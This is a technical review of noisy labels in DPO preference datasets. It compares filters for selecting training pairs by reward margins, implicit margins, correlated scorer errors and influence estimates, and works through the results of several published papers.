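Deng and colleagues argue that label errors do harm even when they favour neither response. In their model, the true reward of a response is a weighted sum of its features, $r(x,y) = \langle \phi(x,y), \omega^* \rangle$, with features $\phi$ and correct weights $\omega^*$. If the better response's true reward is higher by $u$, the labeller perceives a margin of $u+\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is a random error, and labels the pair correctly with probability $\sigma(u+\zeta)$. The weights are then fitted to the labels.

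For positive margins, the logistic curve flattens as it rises, so an error that widens the margin adds less probability than an equal error in the other direction takes away. Suppose the true margin is 2 and the error is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The label is then right 95% of the time in one case and 73% in the other, which averages 84%. Without the error, it would be right 88% of the time. An error-free margin of 1.67 would also give 84%, so training fits a margin of 1.67 instead of 2. The same happens to the other pairs, and the weights move towards zero, which Deng and colleagues call parameter shrinkage. If the errors were enormous, each label would be right about half the time and the best weights would all be zero.

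Their proof assumes that the error is small compared with the margin, which is false for near ties. The assumption turns out to be unnecessary if positive and negative errors are equally likely, because

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(u+\zeta) + \sigma(u-\zeta)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{\sinh u}{\cosh u + \cosh \zeta}.$$

The right-hand side falls towards one half as the error grows, whatever the size of the true margin. With a true margin of 2 and errors of ±4, the learned margin is only 0.23.

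The symmetry of the label errors matters much more. If labellers overrate long answers, the error grows with the difference in length, and training gives length too much weight. This changes the direction of the weight vector as well as its size. Selecting pairs with large margins makes this worse because it favours pairs that differ greatly in length.

The linear reward is a further simplification, because a language model adjusts its features during training. Most pairs also have only one label. As Deng and colleagues note, if some set of weights fits every label, scaling those weights up keeps reducing the loss, so training needs regularisation or early stopping. A model flexible enough to fit the wrong labels too will memorise them, a harm the shrinkage argument doesn't cover.

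It is also unclear how much shrinkage matters by itself. If every margin shrank by the same factor, the ranking of responses would stay the same, and a smaller $\beta$ in DPO would restore the policy. But margins shrink proportionally more when the difference in quality is subtle. With errors of ±1, a true margin of 4 shrinks by 10%, while a true margin of 0.5 shrinks by 21%.

Selecting pairs with large margins has the opposite effect, which Deng and colleagues call parameter inflation. Pairs with large perceived margins are less likely to have reversed labels, but their margins tend to include errors in the label's favour. In the example with a true margin of 2, keeping only the cases with an error of +1 raises the learned margin to 3. The two effects need not cancel exactly.

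The theory also assumes selection on the margin that produced the label, which includes the labeller's error. A filter cannot observe that margin, so it has to rely on other scorers, which have their own errors.

### Two signals and a quarter of the labels wrong

The numbers in this example are invented. A dataset has 64,000 pairs, of which 16,000 have the wrong label. Each of two signals identifies the better response 75% of the time, and its errors are independent of the label errors and the other signal's errors. Each signal therefore agrees with 75% of the right labels and 25% of the wrong ones.

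| Pairs kept | Right labels | Wrong labels | Retention rate | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48,000 | 16,000 | 100% | 25% |
| One signal agrees with the label | 36,000 | 4,000 | 62.5% | 10% |
| Both signals agree | 27,000 | 1,000 | 43.75% | 3.6% |
| At least one of two agrees | 45,000 | 7,000 | 81.25% | 13.5% |

The odds that a label is right start at 3 to 1. Agreement from one signal raises them to 9 to 1, and agreement from both raises them to 27 to 1. If every pair has a clearly better response, the ideal DPO margin is the logarithm of these odds, so label noise shrinks the margin to 1.1, and agreement raises it to 2.2 with one signal and 3.3 with both.

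The two-signal rules differ only in the 24,000 pairs on which the signals disagree. Of these, 18,000 have the right label and 6,000 the wrong one. A quarter are wrong, as in the full dataset, because two equally reliable signals cancel out when they disagree. The lenient rule keeps all of these pairs, unanimity drops them all, and an averaging rule keeps those in which the signal that supports the label has the larger margin. Averaging beats a random choice among these pairs only if larger margins are more reliable, which is doubtful for signals that give tied pairs extreme margins.

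Requiring two signals to agree, instead of relying on one, removes 3,000 wrong labels but also 9,000 right ones. That loss hardly matters to someone who plans to train on only 6,000 pairs, but for someone with a small dataset it could easily do more harm than the noise.

The same example may explain why Yeh and Li found that removing suspect pairs generally worked better than swapping their labels. One signal alone rejects 24,000 pairs, and half of them are labelled correctly, so swapping would fix 12,000 labels and break 12,000. Of the 12,000 pairs that both signals reject, three-quarters are mislabelled. Swapping would still leave one quarter mislabelled, so these pairs would be no cleaner than the original dataset.

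A second signal helps only if it is informative. If it is right only 60% of the time, requiring both signals to agree keeps 23,200 pairs, of which 6.9% are mislabelled. If it guesses at random, the noise stays at 10%, as with one signal, but the filter discards half the pairs that the first signal approved.

### Signals that share errors

Now suppose the two signals tend to fail on the same pairs. The table shows the outcome for different correlations between their errors, with everything else unchanged.

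| Correlation of errors | Both agree: retention | Both agree: share wrong | At least one agrees: retention | At least one agrees: share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.8% | 3.6% | 81.3% | 13.5% |
| 0.25 | 48.4% | 5.6% | 76.6% | 12.8% |
| 0.5 | 53.1% | 7.4% | 71.9% | 12.0% |
| 0.75 | 57.8% | 8.8% | 67.2% | 11.0% |
| 1 | 62.5% | 10.0% | 62.5% | 10.0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, unanimity loses more than half of its advantage over a single signal, and at 1 the second signal adds nothing. The strict and lenient rules also converge as the signals become more alike, so the choice between them matters less.

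The correlation in this table is between errors, which is hard to measure without knowing the right answers. The correlation between margins is easy to measure, but two accurate signals will have correlated margins even if their errors are unrelated, because both tend to favour the right answer. In the example, the verdicts of two signals with unrelated errors have a correlation of 0.2, which rises to 0.6 when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Deng and colleagues observed a weak correlation between external and implicit margins, which suggests that the two signals' errors are not strongly correlated, provided that neither signal is mostly noise.

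Filtering helps even less when a signal shares errors with the labels. If one signal's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the label errors, filtering on that signal keeps 42,000 right labels and 10,000 wrong ones. The share of wrong labels falls from 25% to 19%, whereas it would fall to 10% if the errors were independent. If a second signal had the same fault, its agreement would look like independent confirmation.

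An implicit reward is likely to have this problem because the small model learns any systematic bias in the labels it later checks. Catching that bias requires a second signal that does not share it. Random errors do less harm because the model is trained on three correct labels for every wrong one. It learns a weaker version of the correct pattern and can then flag wrong labels in pairs it was not trained on.

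That is hard to guarantee, because different language models tend to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with one third if wrong answers were random. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions on Hugging Face's leaderboard, it was 42.3%, compared with 12.7%.

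Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed on errors more often. On the Hugging Face data, a shared company was associated with an increase in agreement of 6.6 percentage points, and a shared architecture with an increase of 7.6 points. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they were unrelated. In Kim and colleagues' regression on the HELM data, two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, agree on about 74% of their shared errors.

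Reward models from the top of a leaderboard are individually better, but they may also be more alike. Many share a base model. Both of Deng and colleagues' scorers, for instance, come from the Llama family. Choosing a slightly weaker model with a different base and different training data could give a cleaner dataset. In the worked example, though, a second signal with 60% accuracy and independent errors (6.9% wrong) does only a little better than one with 75% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.5 (7.4% wrong), and it keeps far fewer pairs.

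Kim and colleagues' percentages don't translate directly into the correlations in the table. With only two responses to choose between, two scorers that are both wrong always agree, so what matters is how often they are wrong together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. The paper tentatively attributes these to overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architectures. But an unexpected outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, even if they reasoned independently, so part of the correlation comes from the events themselves. Neither study involved reward models, and the error correlation between two typical reward models could be close to these figures or well below them.

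Some errors that reward models share have a known cause that can be removed. In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, which develops the preference divergence method of *Beyond Single*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small reward model for each aspect of quality. All these models were prone to favouring long answers. To correct this, the researchers balanced the training pairs so that the chosen response was less often the longer one, and added a length penalty to the reward models' loss. Policies trained on data selected without these corrections performed worse.

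### What disagreement says about the noise rate

Measuring how much noise a filter removes requires a reliable label for each pair, and few studies have one. They usually use another model's output instead. Yeh and Li describe an early example by Wang and colleagues, who trained several reward models on a preference dataset and found that a significant proportion of its pairs had a negative margin. They took a negative margin as a sign of a possible labelling mistake.

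In most of the datasets that Djuhera and colleagues checked in the same way, 20–30% of pairs failed, but some of those failures may be errors by their reward model, FsfairX. If the errors are independent, with labels wrong at rate $\varepsilon$ and the model wrong at rate $e$, the share of pairs on which they disagree is

$$d = \varepsilon(1-e) + e(1-\varepsilon).$$

If a reward model disagrees with 25% of the labels, the implied share of wrong labels depends on the model's own error rate. That share is 25% if the model is perfect, 19% if it errs on 10% of pairs, 14% if it errs on 15%, and zero if it errs on 25%.

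The worked example, with both error rates at 25%, implies 37.5% disagreement, well above what Djuhera and colleagues measured. Either the labels and reward models are more accurate than in the example, or their errors overlap. At the same error rates, an error correlation of one third would reduce disagreement to 25%, and 16.7% of the labels the filter kept would be wrong. The errors may well overlap, because the training data for FsfairX included UltraFeedback and Anthropic's helpful and harmless data.

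Djuhera and colleagues repeated the check on two datasets with a Skywork reward model, to avoid relying on one scorer, and found a similar overall distribution of margins. Two models can produce the same distribution while flagging different pairs, so this result offers only limited support. Cross-tabulating the flagged pairs would show how far the two models agree.

Human re-annotation avoids some of this circularity, but people also disagree. Djuhera and colleagues cite human agreement of only 59–68% for UltraFeedback as a reason to expect noisy labels. The formula for $d$ also applies here, with the human's error rate in place of the model's, so a disagreement of 32–41% does not mean that a third of the labels are wrong. Having several careful readers relabel a small sample would be more informative than relabelling a large one once.

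### The reward-coherence filter

Djuhera and colleagues' reward-coherence filter removes every pair that fails their reward model's check. The table compares models trained with DPO on the full and filtered datasets by their average score on 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following, mathematics and code.

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B, unfiltered | Llama-3.1-8B, filtered | Qwen-2.5-7B, unfiltered | Qwen-2.5-7B, filtered |
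|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 54.94 | 59.56 | 60.48 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 52.85 | 58.39 | 59.04 |
| ORPO | 52.09 | 52.96 | 58.52 | 59.09 |
| HelpSteer2 | 50.44 | 51.36 | 57.02 | 58.56 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 50.62 | 58.11 | 58.82 |

Each of the ten gains is small, at about 0.5 to 1.5 points, but all are positive, and the filter achieves them with less data. The smallest gain for Llama is on Code-Preference-Pairs, where the chosen program works and the rejected one contains a deliberately inserted bug. The reward model disagreed with fewer of those labels, so the filter had less to remove.

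A test on the newer HelpSteer3 dataset is relevant to the inflation argument. The coherence filter raised the average by 0.72 points for Llama and 0.37 for Qwen, while keeping only the 40% of pairs with the largest margins lowered it by 1.08 and 0.67 points. If large margins offset the effects of noise, keeping those pairs should have raised the average. The margin filter may have removed too much data or too many kinds of task, but the result still shows that a correct sign and a large margin are separate criteria.

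The coherence filter looks much worse in another experiment. Djuhera and colleagues pooled all five datasets, tried several ways of selecting from the pool, and compared the results with TuluDPO, the best single dataset.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO, unfiltered | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| Pool, coherence filter only | 51.74 | 57.77 |
| Pool, prompt-quality filter only | 53.29 | 58.18 |
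| Pool, quality and task filters, no coherence filter | 52.86 | 58.79 |
| Pool, all filters combined | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The second row compares against TuluDPO rather than the unfiltered pool, so it does not show that the coherence filter did harm. The pool contains weaker datasets and a lot of code, which checking the order of two responses cannot correct. Once the quality and task filters had dealt with those problems, adding the coherence filter raised the average by 3.2 points for Llama and 3.3 for Qwen, more than it gained on any single dataset.

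These signals complement one another because they detect different defects. A reward margin indicates which response is better but not whether the prompt makes sense. A second reward model would mostly repeat the same comparison and share some of the first model's errors. Grading the prompts with a language model, here Llama-3.3-70B, can detect a fault that no reward margin measures directly. The grades are not fully independent of the reward scores, since Djuhera and colleagues found that better prompts also tend to get higher-scoring responses, but each filter still removed many pairs that the other would have kept.

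### Disagreement between criteria

So far, we have assumed that each pair has one better response and that its label is either correct or incorrect. This assumption doesn't hold when signals measure different things. If one response is more honest and the other more helpful, two signals can disagree about the pair and both be correct.

In UltraFeedback, Zhang and colleagues count nearly 30% of samples with an explicit conflict between the aspects of quality that GPT-4 scored. In their main setting, each pair has a label for one aspect only, such as helpfulness. Small reward models for the other aspects score the pair too. Their version of DPO for $\kappa$ aspects has the loss

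$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\kappa M - \sum_{k' \neq k} m_{k'}\Big),$$

where $M$ is the policy's implicit margin, $k$ is the aspect that supplied the label and $m_{k'}$ are the margins for the other aspects. The sum, with its minus sign, is the preference divergence. At $M = 0$, a pair whose other margins add up to 1 has a gradient weight of 0.73, and one whose other margins add up to −1 has a weight of 0.27. Conflicting pairs therefore count for less.

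For selection, the researchers drop the special loss, rescale each margin, clip it to between −1 and 1, and keep the pairs with the most negative divergence. This ranks pairs by the sum of the other aspects' margins, which is an averaging rule. With three other aspects, a pair with margins of 1, 1 and −0.5 outranks a pair with margins of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, even though one aspect opposes the first pair's label. Clipping limits how much a single extreme margin can contribute.

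They also built versions of the dataset with more conflicts, which is similar to deliberately adding noise. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training pairs | 10% conflict | 30% conflict |
|---|---|---|
| All | 21.14 | 16.44 |
| Random 30% | 19.56 | 18.82 |
| 30% chosen with one overall reward model | 23.34 | 21.76 |
| 30% chosen by preference divergence | 26.11 | 24.71 |

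Training on the full dataset lost 4.7 points as conflicts increased, a little over two standard errors. Both selection methods lost about 1.5 points, which is within sampling error. At the higher conflict level, even a random subset did better than the full dataset, so part of the protection comes from training on a smaller amount of conflicting data, regardless of which pairs are removed. The aspect models beat the overall reward model by about 3 points at both levels, or roughly one and a half standard errors each time, so an advantage for several signals over one is plausible here but not established.

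Training on the most conflicting pairs made policies worse than the starting model in a test on an application for Taobao Live, a shopping service. Policies trained on the 30% of pairs with the most conflict scored 0.48, where 1 means parity with the starting model. Policies trained on random pairs scored 1.18, and those trained on the least conflicting pairs scored 1.43.

Zhang and colleagues define conflicts as arising mainly from poor data, not from real trade-offs between aspects. But a label that marks a blunt answer as more honest may be accurate even when the other aspects favour a tactful one. Dropping the pair makes sense if the goal is one overall standard of quality, but it makes less sense if honesty should sometimes outweigh the other aspects, because the filter removes the pairs in which it does.

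### Minority preferences

People can also apply the same criterion and still want different answers. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, studied what DPO does with such preferences. They took survey questions on global issues, turned the possible answers into short dialogues, and built preference pairs in which the chosen opinions occurred as often as they do in the United States, Pakistan or South Africa. No label in this design is wrong, since each records an opinion that some people in that country hold.

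When GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B were trained with DPO, the implicit margins rose on test pairs that favoured the most common opinion. On pairs that favoured the least common one, the margins started negative and fell further. When some pairs rank answer A above answer B and others rank B above A, they push the policy in opposite directions, and the policy learns the more frequent preference.

An implicit reward from a model trained this way would flag minority preferences as labelling errors, and an external reward model fitted to majority judgements might well flag them too. Suppose that in the worked example, the 16,000 "wrong" labels accurately record what a quarter of the annotators prefer, and that both signals reflect the majority view 75% of the time. Requiring both signals to agree with the label would then cut the minority's share of the dataset from 25% to 3.6%. The ideal DPO margin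 in favour of the majority's answer would triple, from 1.1 to 3.3, and the policy would end up far more one-sided than the population even though the filter worked as designed.

Better combination rules cannot solve this, because the margins look the same in both cases. Yao and colleagues change the training method instead. Their model first learns to predict opinions in proportion to how common they are, and then learns which response fits each opinion. Conflicting pairs no longer contradict each other, because each applies only under its own opinion. In their experiments, this brought the model's distribution of opinions closer to the target, while DPO moved it further away. The method needs data that record the opinion behind each preference, which ordinary preference datasets lack.

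Annotator identities, where a dataset includes them, offer an easier check. Suppose a filter keeps 70% of most annotators' pairs but only 20% of the pairs from a few others. Those few may have been careless, or they may share a view that the signals don't represent. Showing annotators the same pair twice can help distinguish these explanations, because careless annotators tend to contradict themselves, while people with an unusual preference mostly give the same answer again.

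## Which pairs to keep: large, middling or small margins

Most combination rules favour pairs with higher scores, but published filters differ in which margins they favour. Deng and colleagues keep pairs with large margins on every signal, while Qi and colleagues keep pairs with small implicit margins. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*, favour pairs with a large external margin and a small implicit one. LossDiff-IRM, from *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, scores pairs in two ways, discards both ends of each ranking and keeps the middle for training.

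Three invented pairs show how much these answers differ. For each pair, the first number is the external margin and the second is the implicit margin, both on a common scale.

| Rule | 20 and 20 | 20 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large on every signal (BeeS) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Small implicit margin | 3 | 1= | 1= |
| Large external, small implicit | 2= | 1 | 2= |
| Middle of both rankings | dropped | dropped | kept |

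With clips at −2 and 38, the BeeS scores are 0.60, 0.09 and 0.01. The last row assumes that 20 lies above each band's upper limit and 1 lies inside each band. LossDiff-IRM uses no external margin, so in that row the first number stands for its other score. Every pair in the table ranks first, alone or tied, under at least one rule, and ranks last or is dropped under another.

### Small implicit margins

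One of Qi and colleagues' two arguments for small margins rests on the claim that DPO's gradient weight, $\sigma(-m)$, peaks at a margin of zero. This is true only if no margin is negative, because the weight keeps rising towards 1 as the margin falls below zero. They exclude negative margins from the argument as signs of inverted preferences, but their filter ranks pairs by signed margin and so selects the most negative ones first.

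The other argument for keeping small-margin pairs is that their labels carry more information. If the scoring model gives the chosen response a 50% chance of being preferred, the label carries one bit on average, compared with about 0.3 bits at 95%. This is a good reason to train on a pair when the label is correct and the scorer's estimate doesn't reflect a real difference between the responses. When the responses are equally good, the label is random and the extra information is noise.

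Qi and colleagues tested the rule on four datasets, keeping the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins. One dataset, SHP, has 385,000 human preferences, and the other three are synthetic. They trained a 2B reward model and, separately, an 8B policy that won 2.57% of AlpacaEval 2.0 comparisons before DPO. The table gives the reward model's RewardBench accuracy and the policy's length-controlled win rate, both in per cent.

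| Dataset | Reward model: smallest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs | Policy: smallest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.56 | 68.82 | 70.08 | 17.92 | 16.58 | 17.84 |
| Skywork | 75.88 | 71.89 | 78.12 | 20.56 | 19.60 | 18.13 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.27 | 70.18 | 73.91 | 18.41 | 17.53 | 18.44 |
| RLHFlow | 75.24 | 73.92 | 75.62 | 19.85 | 18.57 | 18.74 |

Pairs with small margins beat randomly chosen pairs in all eight comparisons. The gains for policies are only 0.9 to 1.3 points, and each has a standard error of about 1.9 points. The gains for reward models are larger, at 1.3 to 4.0 points. In a further test on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, the pairs with the smallest margins gave 70.52%, random pairs 67.98% and the full dataset 71.08%.

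The reward model trained on the selected pairs has a lower total score than the one trained on the full dataset for three of the four datasets. The paper claims to beat full-data training in "over 67.5% of cases", but its reward model results show this for 11 of the 20 scores, counting totals. The selected pairs gave lower reasoning accuracy than the full data on all four datasets, and lower reasoning accuracy than random pairs on three.

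These experiments did not test the obvious alternative of keeping the pairs with the largest implicit margins. The closest method tested was SDPO, which favours pairs with a large policy margin and low reward model uncertainty. SDPO did no better than random pairs on length-controlled win rate for any of the four datasets, but because it also selects for low uncertainty, this is weak evidence about selecting for large margins alone.

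### A large external margin and a small implicit one

Huang and colleagues argue that filters based on one kind of margin often give contradictory verdicts on the same pair. Their metric, alignment potential, measures the gap between the policy's current implicit margin and the external margin it should reach. In its simplest form, with both margins on a common scale, the gap is

$$A = m_{\text{ex}} - m_{\text{im}}.$$

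A pair scores highly if the external model gives it a large margin and the policy has not yet learned the difference. Pairs with margins of 20 and 20 or 1 and 1 both score low, the first because the policy has already learned the difference and the second because there was little to learn. Fisch and colleagues' distillation method trains the policy to close the same gap between the two margins.

The formula subtracts the second margin from the first, so it treats agreement between the signals very differently from the earlier combination rules. A pair with margins of −5 and −30 scores 25, even though both margins indicate that its label is wrong, while a pair with margins of 20 and 1 scores only 19. A filter that uses this difference therefore needs a separate minimum for the external margin.

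The result also depends on when the implicit margin is measured. Before DPO begins, every implicit margin is zero, so the formula ranks pairs by external margin alone. The implicit margin affects the ranking only once the policy has had some preference training, or if the implicit reward doesn't use a reference model, as in SimPO.

### Middling influence

LossDiff-IRM starts from the effect of one pair on the policy's performance elsewhere. The direct test would train the policy twice, with and without the pair, and compare the results on a validation set. Repeating this for 50,000 pairs would take 50,001 training runs. An influence function estimates the effect from gradients instead. If $\ell(\theta;d)$ is the loss on pair $d$ and $L_{\text{val}}(\theta)$ is the average validation loss, a small training step of size $\eta$ on the pair changes the validation loss by about

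$$-\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta)^{\top}\, \nabla \ell(\theta;d).$$

The pair's influence is the product of the two gradients. It is positive if training on the pair would lower the validation loss and negative if it would raise it. The full formula also includes the curvature of the training loss, which the researchers leave out because it takes too much computation.

For DPO, a pair's influence is scaled by the gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$, so a pair that the policy has already learned has an influence near zero, whatever its quality. A pair unrelated to the validation set also has an influence near zero, so the middle of the ranking mixes learned pairs with unrelated ones.

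To find out which part of the ranking helps, the researchers took 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback. They trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, for five epochs (passes over the data) and computed every pair's influence after each epoch. They then split the pairs into three equal groups and continued training on each group separately.

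Training on the low-influence third of pairs raised the test loss and pushed the average test margin below zero. The middle third steadily lowered the loss and widened the margin. The high-influence third lowered the loss at first, but the loss later rose while the average margin kept growing. The researchers interpret this as overfitting, in which a few margins become very wide while many others shrink. Their truncated influence function therefore keeps only pairs whose influence falls between a lower and an upper limit.

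The evidence against keeping the low third is stronger than the evidence against keeping the high third. Early stopping might have kept most of the benefit of the high-influence pairs, and measured by average margin, those pairs continued to help throughout training.

The researchers also argue that errors in the validation labels distort the influence scores and make the top of the ranking less reliable. But if the resulting errors in the scores are normally distributed and independent of the true influence, pairs with higher scores still have higher true influence on average, so this unreliability alone doesn't make the middle of the ranking better. The case for an upper limit therefore depends on the observed overfitting.

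### Two cheap substitutes for influence

Computing exact influence for those 5,000 pairs with Llama-3.2-1B took about ten hours on one H100 GPU. LossDiff-IRM replaces exact influence with two scores that need no gradients, and computing them took five minutes.

LossDiff, the loss difference, uses a second copy of the policy trained on the validation set, with parameters $\theta_{\text{val}}$:

$$\text{LossDiff}(d) = \ell(\theta;d) - \ell(\theta_{\text{val}};d).$$

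LossDiff measures how much validation training lowers the loss on the pair, whereas influence measures how much training on the pair lowers the validation loss. For one small gradient step, the two are proportional because both depend on the same product of gradients. Validation training takes many steps in practice, so the match is only approximate. On Qwen3-0.6B, the correlation between LossDiff and influence was 0.77.

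The other score is the policy's own implicit reward margin (IRM) after brief training. Its correlation with influence reached 0.67 on Llama-3.2-1B but fell to 0.06 by the fifth epoch, so a long warm-up would make IRM almost useless as a substitute for influence.

LossDiff-IRM keeps a pair only if its LossDiff and IRM scores both fall within their middle ranges. The researchers compared its choices with those of exact truncated influence, using the overlap coefficient, which is the number of shared pairs divided by the size of the smaller selection. On Qwen3-0.6B after one epoch, the overlap was 0.70 for LossDiff, 0.69 for IRM and 0.78 for the combination. On Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 0.67, 0.70 and 0.77.

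These figures are less impressive when compared with chance. The expected overlap between two unrelated selections equals the retention rate of the larger one, so if each kept 60% of the pairs, the expected overlap would be 0.60. The combination still improves on either score alone at every checkpoint the researchers tested, which supports their claim that the two substitutes make different errors.

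The middle also includes most of the pairs. For the 8B models, LossDiff-IRM keeps 64% of them. The single-score versions keep 80%, so each removes only about a tenth of the pairs at each end. LossDiff-IRM would therefore keep a pair at the 85th percentile on both scores.

### Results for LossDiff-IRM

The main experiments used five models, with about 49,000 UltraFeedback pairs for training and another 12,000 for validation. The table gives length-controlled win rates, in per cent, against each model's starting point. The external filter uses margins from a 1.4B reward model and keeps 64% of the pairs. The test prompts comprise 1,000 from UltraFeedback, 805 from AlpacaEval and 80 from Vicuna-Bench.

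| Model and training pairs | UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval | Vicuna-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all pairs | 77.61 | 78.41 | 73.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, external margin | 82.68 | 83.76 | 76.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, alignment potential | 79.99 | 80.88 | 74.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LossDiff-IRM | 83.97 | 87.08 | 86.88 |
| Qwen3-8B, all pairs | 61.41 | 63.85 | 62.14 |
| Qwen3-8B, external margin | 64.19 | 69.35 | 66.25 |
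| Qwen3-8B, alignment potential | 67.84 | 71.11 | 66.87 |
| Qwen3-8B, LossDiff-IRM | 67.32 | 71.52 | 67.19 |

LossDiff-IRM beat full-data training by an average of about 9 points on Llama and 7 on Qwen when the average included Arena-Hard, a harder benchmark with 500 prompts. The paper's headline gain of 13.58% is larger because it is relative to the full-data win rate. The smaller dataset does not explain the gain on Llama, since training on a random 64% of the pairs did worse than training on all of them.

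The lead over the external filter is less certain. On Llama, it is 1.3 points on UltraFeedback and 3.3 on AlpacaEval, with standard errors of about 1.7 and 1.8 points. The 10-point lead on Vicuna-Bench has a standard error of about 6. The advantage is probably real because it appears consistently across models, but the external filter used a small reward model, and a stronger one might have closed the gap.

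Some methods did better than LossDiff-IRM on Qwen3-8B. Alignment potential scored 0.5 points higher on UltraFeedback. RS-DPO, which generates new pairs instead of selecting existing ones, had win rates of 74.07% on AlpacaEval and 71.90% on Vicuna-Bench. With SLiC, a training method whose loss falls to zero once the margin reaches 1, the external filter beat LossDiff-IRM on Vicuna-Bench (63.44% against 61.12%) and narrowly on Arena-Hard (62.27% against 62.20%).

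Alignment potential beat the external filter on all three benchmarks for Qwen but lost on all three for Llama. This fits the researchers' view that a pair's value depends on the model. The pairs they selected for different models also overlapped more within a model family than between families.

LossDiff accounts for most of the gain on Llama. LossDiff alone gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 84.36%, compared with 77.25% for IRM alone, which was slightly below the result for the full dataset. On the much smaller Pythia-410M, IRM did a little better than LossDiff. The combination beat both scores on both models. Pythia-410M was also small enough to compute exact truncated influence, and using LossDiff-IRM instead lowered the AlpacaEval win rate only slightly, from 86.19% to 85.16%.

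LossDiff needs labelled validation data, although the labels can be noisy. With 40% of the validation labels reversed, LossDiff-IRM still reached 80.37% on AlpacaEval with Llama, two points above full-data training. Adding the validation pairs to the ordinary training set did not help, so extra data alone does not explain the gain.

The method saves no training time. If both preparatory stages last one epoch, the policy trains once on the training set, its copy trains once on the validation set, and the final run makes two passes over 64% of the training set. That comes to about 124,000 pair updates, compared with 98,000 for two passes over the full training set. Scoring the pairs for an 8B model added more than two hours.

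### Possible reasons for the conflict

Keeping pairs with large margins should help more when the data is noisier, because a small or negative margin is then more likely to mean a wrong label. But Deng et al. and Qi et al. both used UltraFeedback and made opposite recommendations, so differences between datasets cannot fully explain the disagreement. Neither paper reports testing the effect of noise directly by reversing a known share of labels and running both filters on the same data.

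The scoring model explains more of the conflict. Each paper means something different by a high implicit margin.

| Rule | Source of the implicit margin | Meaning given to a high margin |
|---|---|---|
| BeeS | Small separate model trained on a sample of the dataset | A clear preference |
| Small implicit margin | Public model that has already had preference training | An easy pair |
| Alignment potential | The policy itself | Little left to learn |
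| LossDiff-IRM | The policy itself after a warm-up | Useful up to a limit |

The scorer in BeeS is trained on only about 3% of UltraFeedback, so a high margin on an unseen pair suggests that the pair's label follows a pattern found elsewhere in the dataset. A policy that has already trained on a pair can give it a high margin simply because it has learned the label. It is therefore consistent to keep high-margin pairs in the first case and drop them in the second.

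This difference between scorers may also explain conflicting results on negative margins. Deng and colleagues found that the pairs with the most negative implicit margins made the policy much worse, yet Qi and colleagues selected such pairs first and still did slightly better than random selection. With a scorer trained on the dataset, a strongly negative margin suggests that the label contradicts the rest of the data. With a public model, it may only mean that the model and the dataset reflect different standards. Qi and colleagues tried three families of scorer, all of them public models with broad training. Repeating their selection with a small model trained on a sample of the dataset would test this explanation.

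Small margins helped reward models most on RewardBench's harder chat questions, which require fine distinctions. Reward models trained on small-margin pairs from SHP answered 63.42% of these questions correctly, compared with 51.55% for random pairs. On Skywork, the figures were 77.85% and 64.25%. Fine distinctions help less when a policy is judged on ordinary chat, which fits the much smaller differences in win rate. The evidence for keeping small-margin pairs is therefore stronger for reward models than for policies.

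The policy's starting point may also matter. Deng and colleagues included a filter, Low-Gap, that keeps pairs whose responses have nearly equal instruction-following difficulty scores. The next table gives its length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for Llama-3-8B.

| Dataset and model | Random pairs | Low-Gap | BeeS |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Base | 12.33 | 13.93 | 19.53 |
| UltraFeedback, Instruct | 22.74 | 28.19 | 30.03 |
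| Llama-UltraFeedback, Base | 11.58 | 11.12 | 21.67 |
| Llama-UltraFeedback, Instruct | 31.51 | 34.95 | 36.36 |

Low-Gap came within two points of BeeS on the Instruct model but was 6 to 11 points behind on the Base model. This may be because a model needs clearer examples until it has had preference training, after which it can use subtle pairs. This explanation is more tentative than the other two, because Low-Gap does not use implicit margins and Qi and colleagues' policy had no earlier preference training either.

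### How quickly DPO learns a pair

Deng and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both argue partly from the speed of learning. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, study how DPO's rate of convergence depends on $\beta$ and the preference dataset. They group DPO with methods that learn from the outcomes of comparisons without seeing the rewards. Training with these methods brings the model's preference probabilities closer to the true ones.

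A calculation for one isolated pair shows why a single measure of speed can mislead. Suppose that people prefer the chosen response with probability $p^*$ and that training sees their preferences in that proportion. The policy's margin $m$ then approaches the target $m^* = \log(p^*/(1-p^*))$. If the log-ratio difference behind the margin is the only parameter, one gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the margin by

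$$\Delta m = -\eta\,\beta^2\,[\sigma(m) - p^*].$$

Close to the target, each step removes a fraction of about $\eta\beta^2 p^*(1-p^*)$ of the remaining distance.

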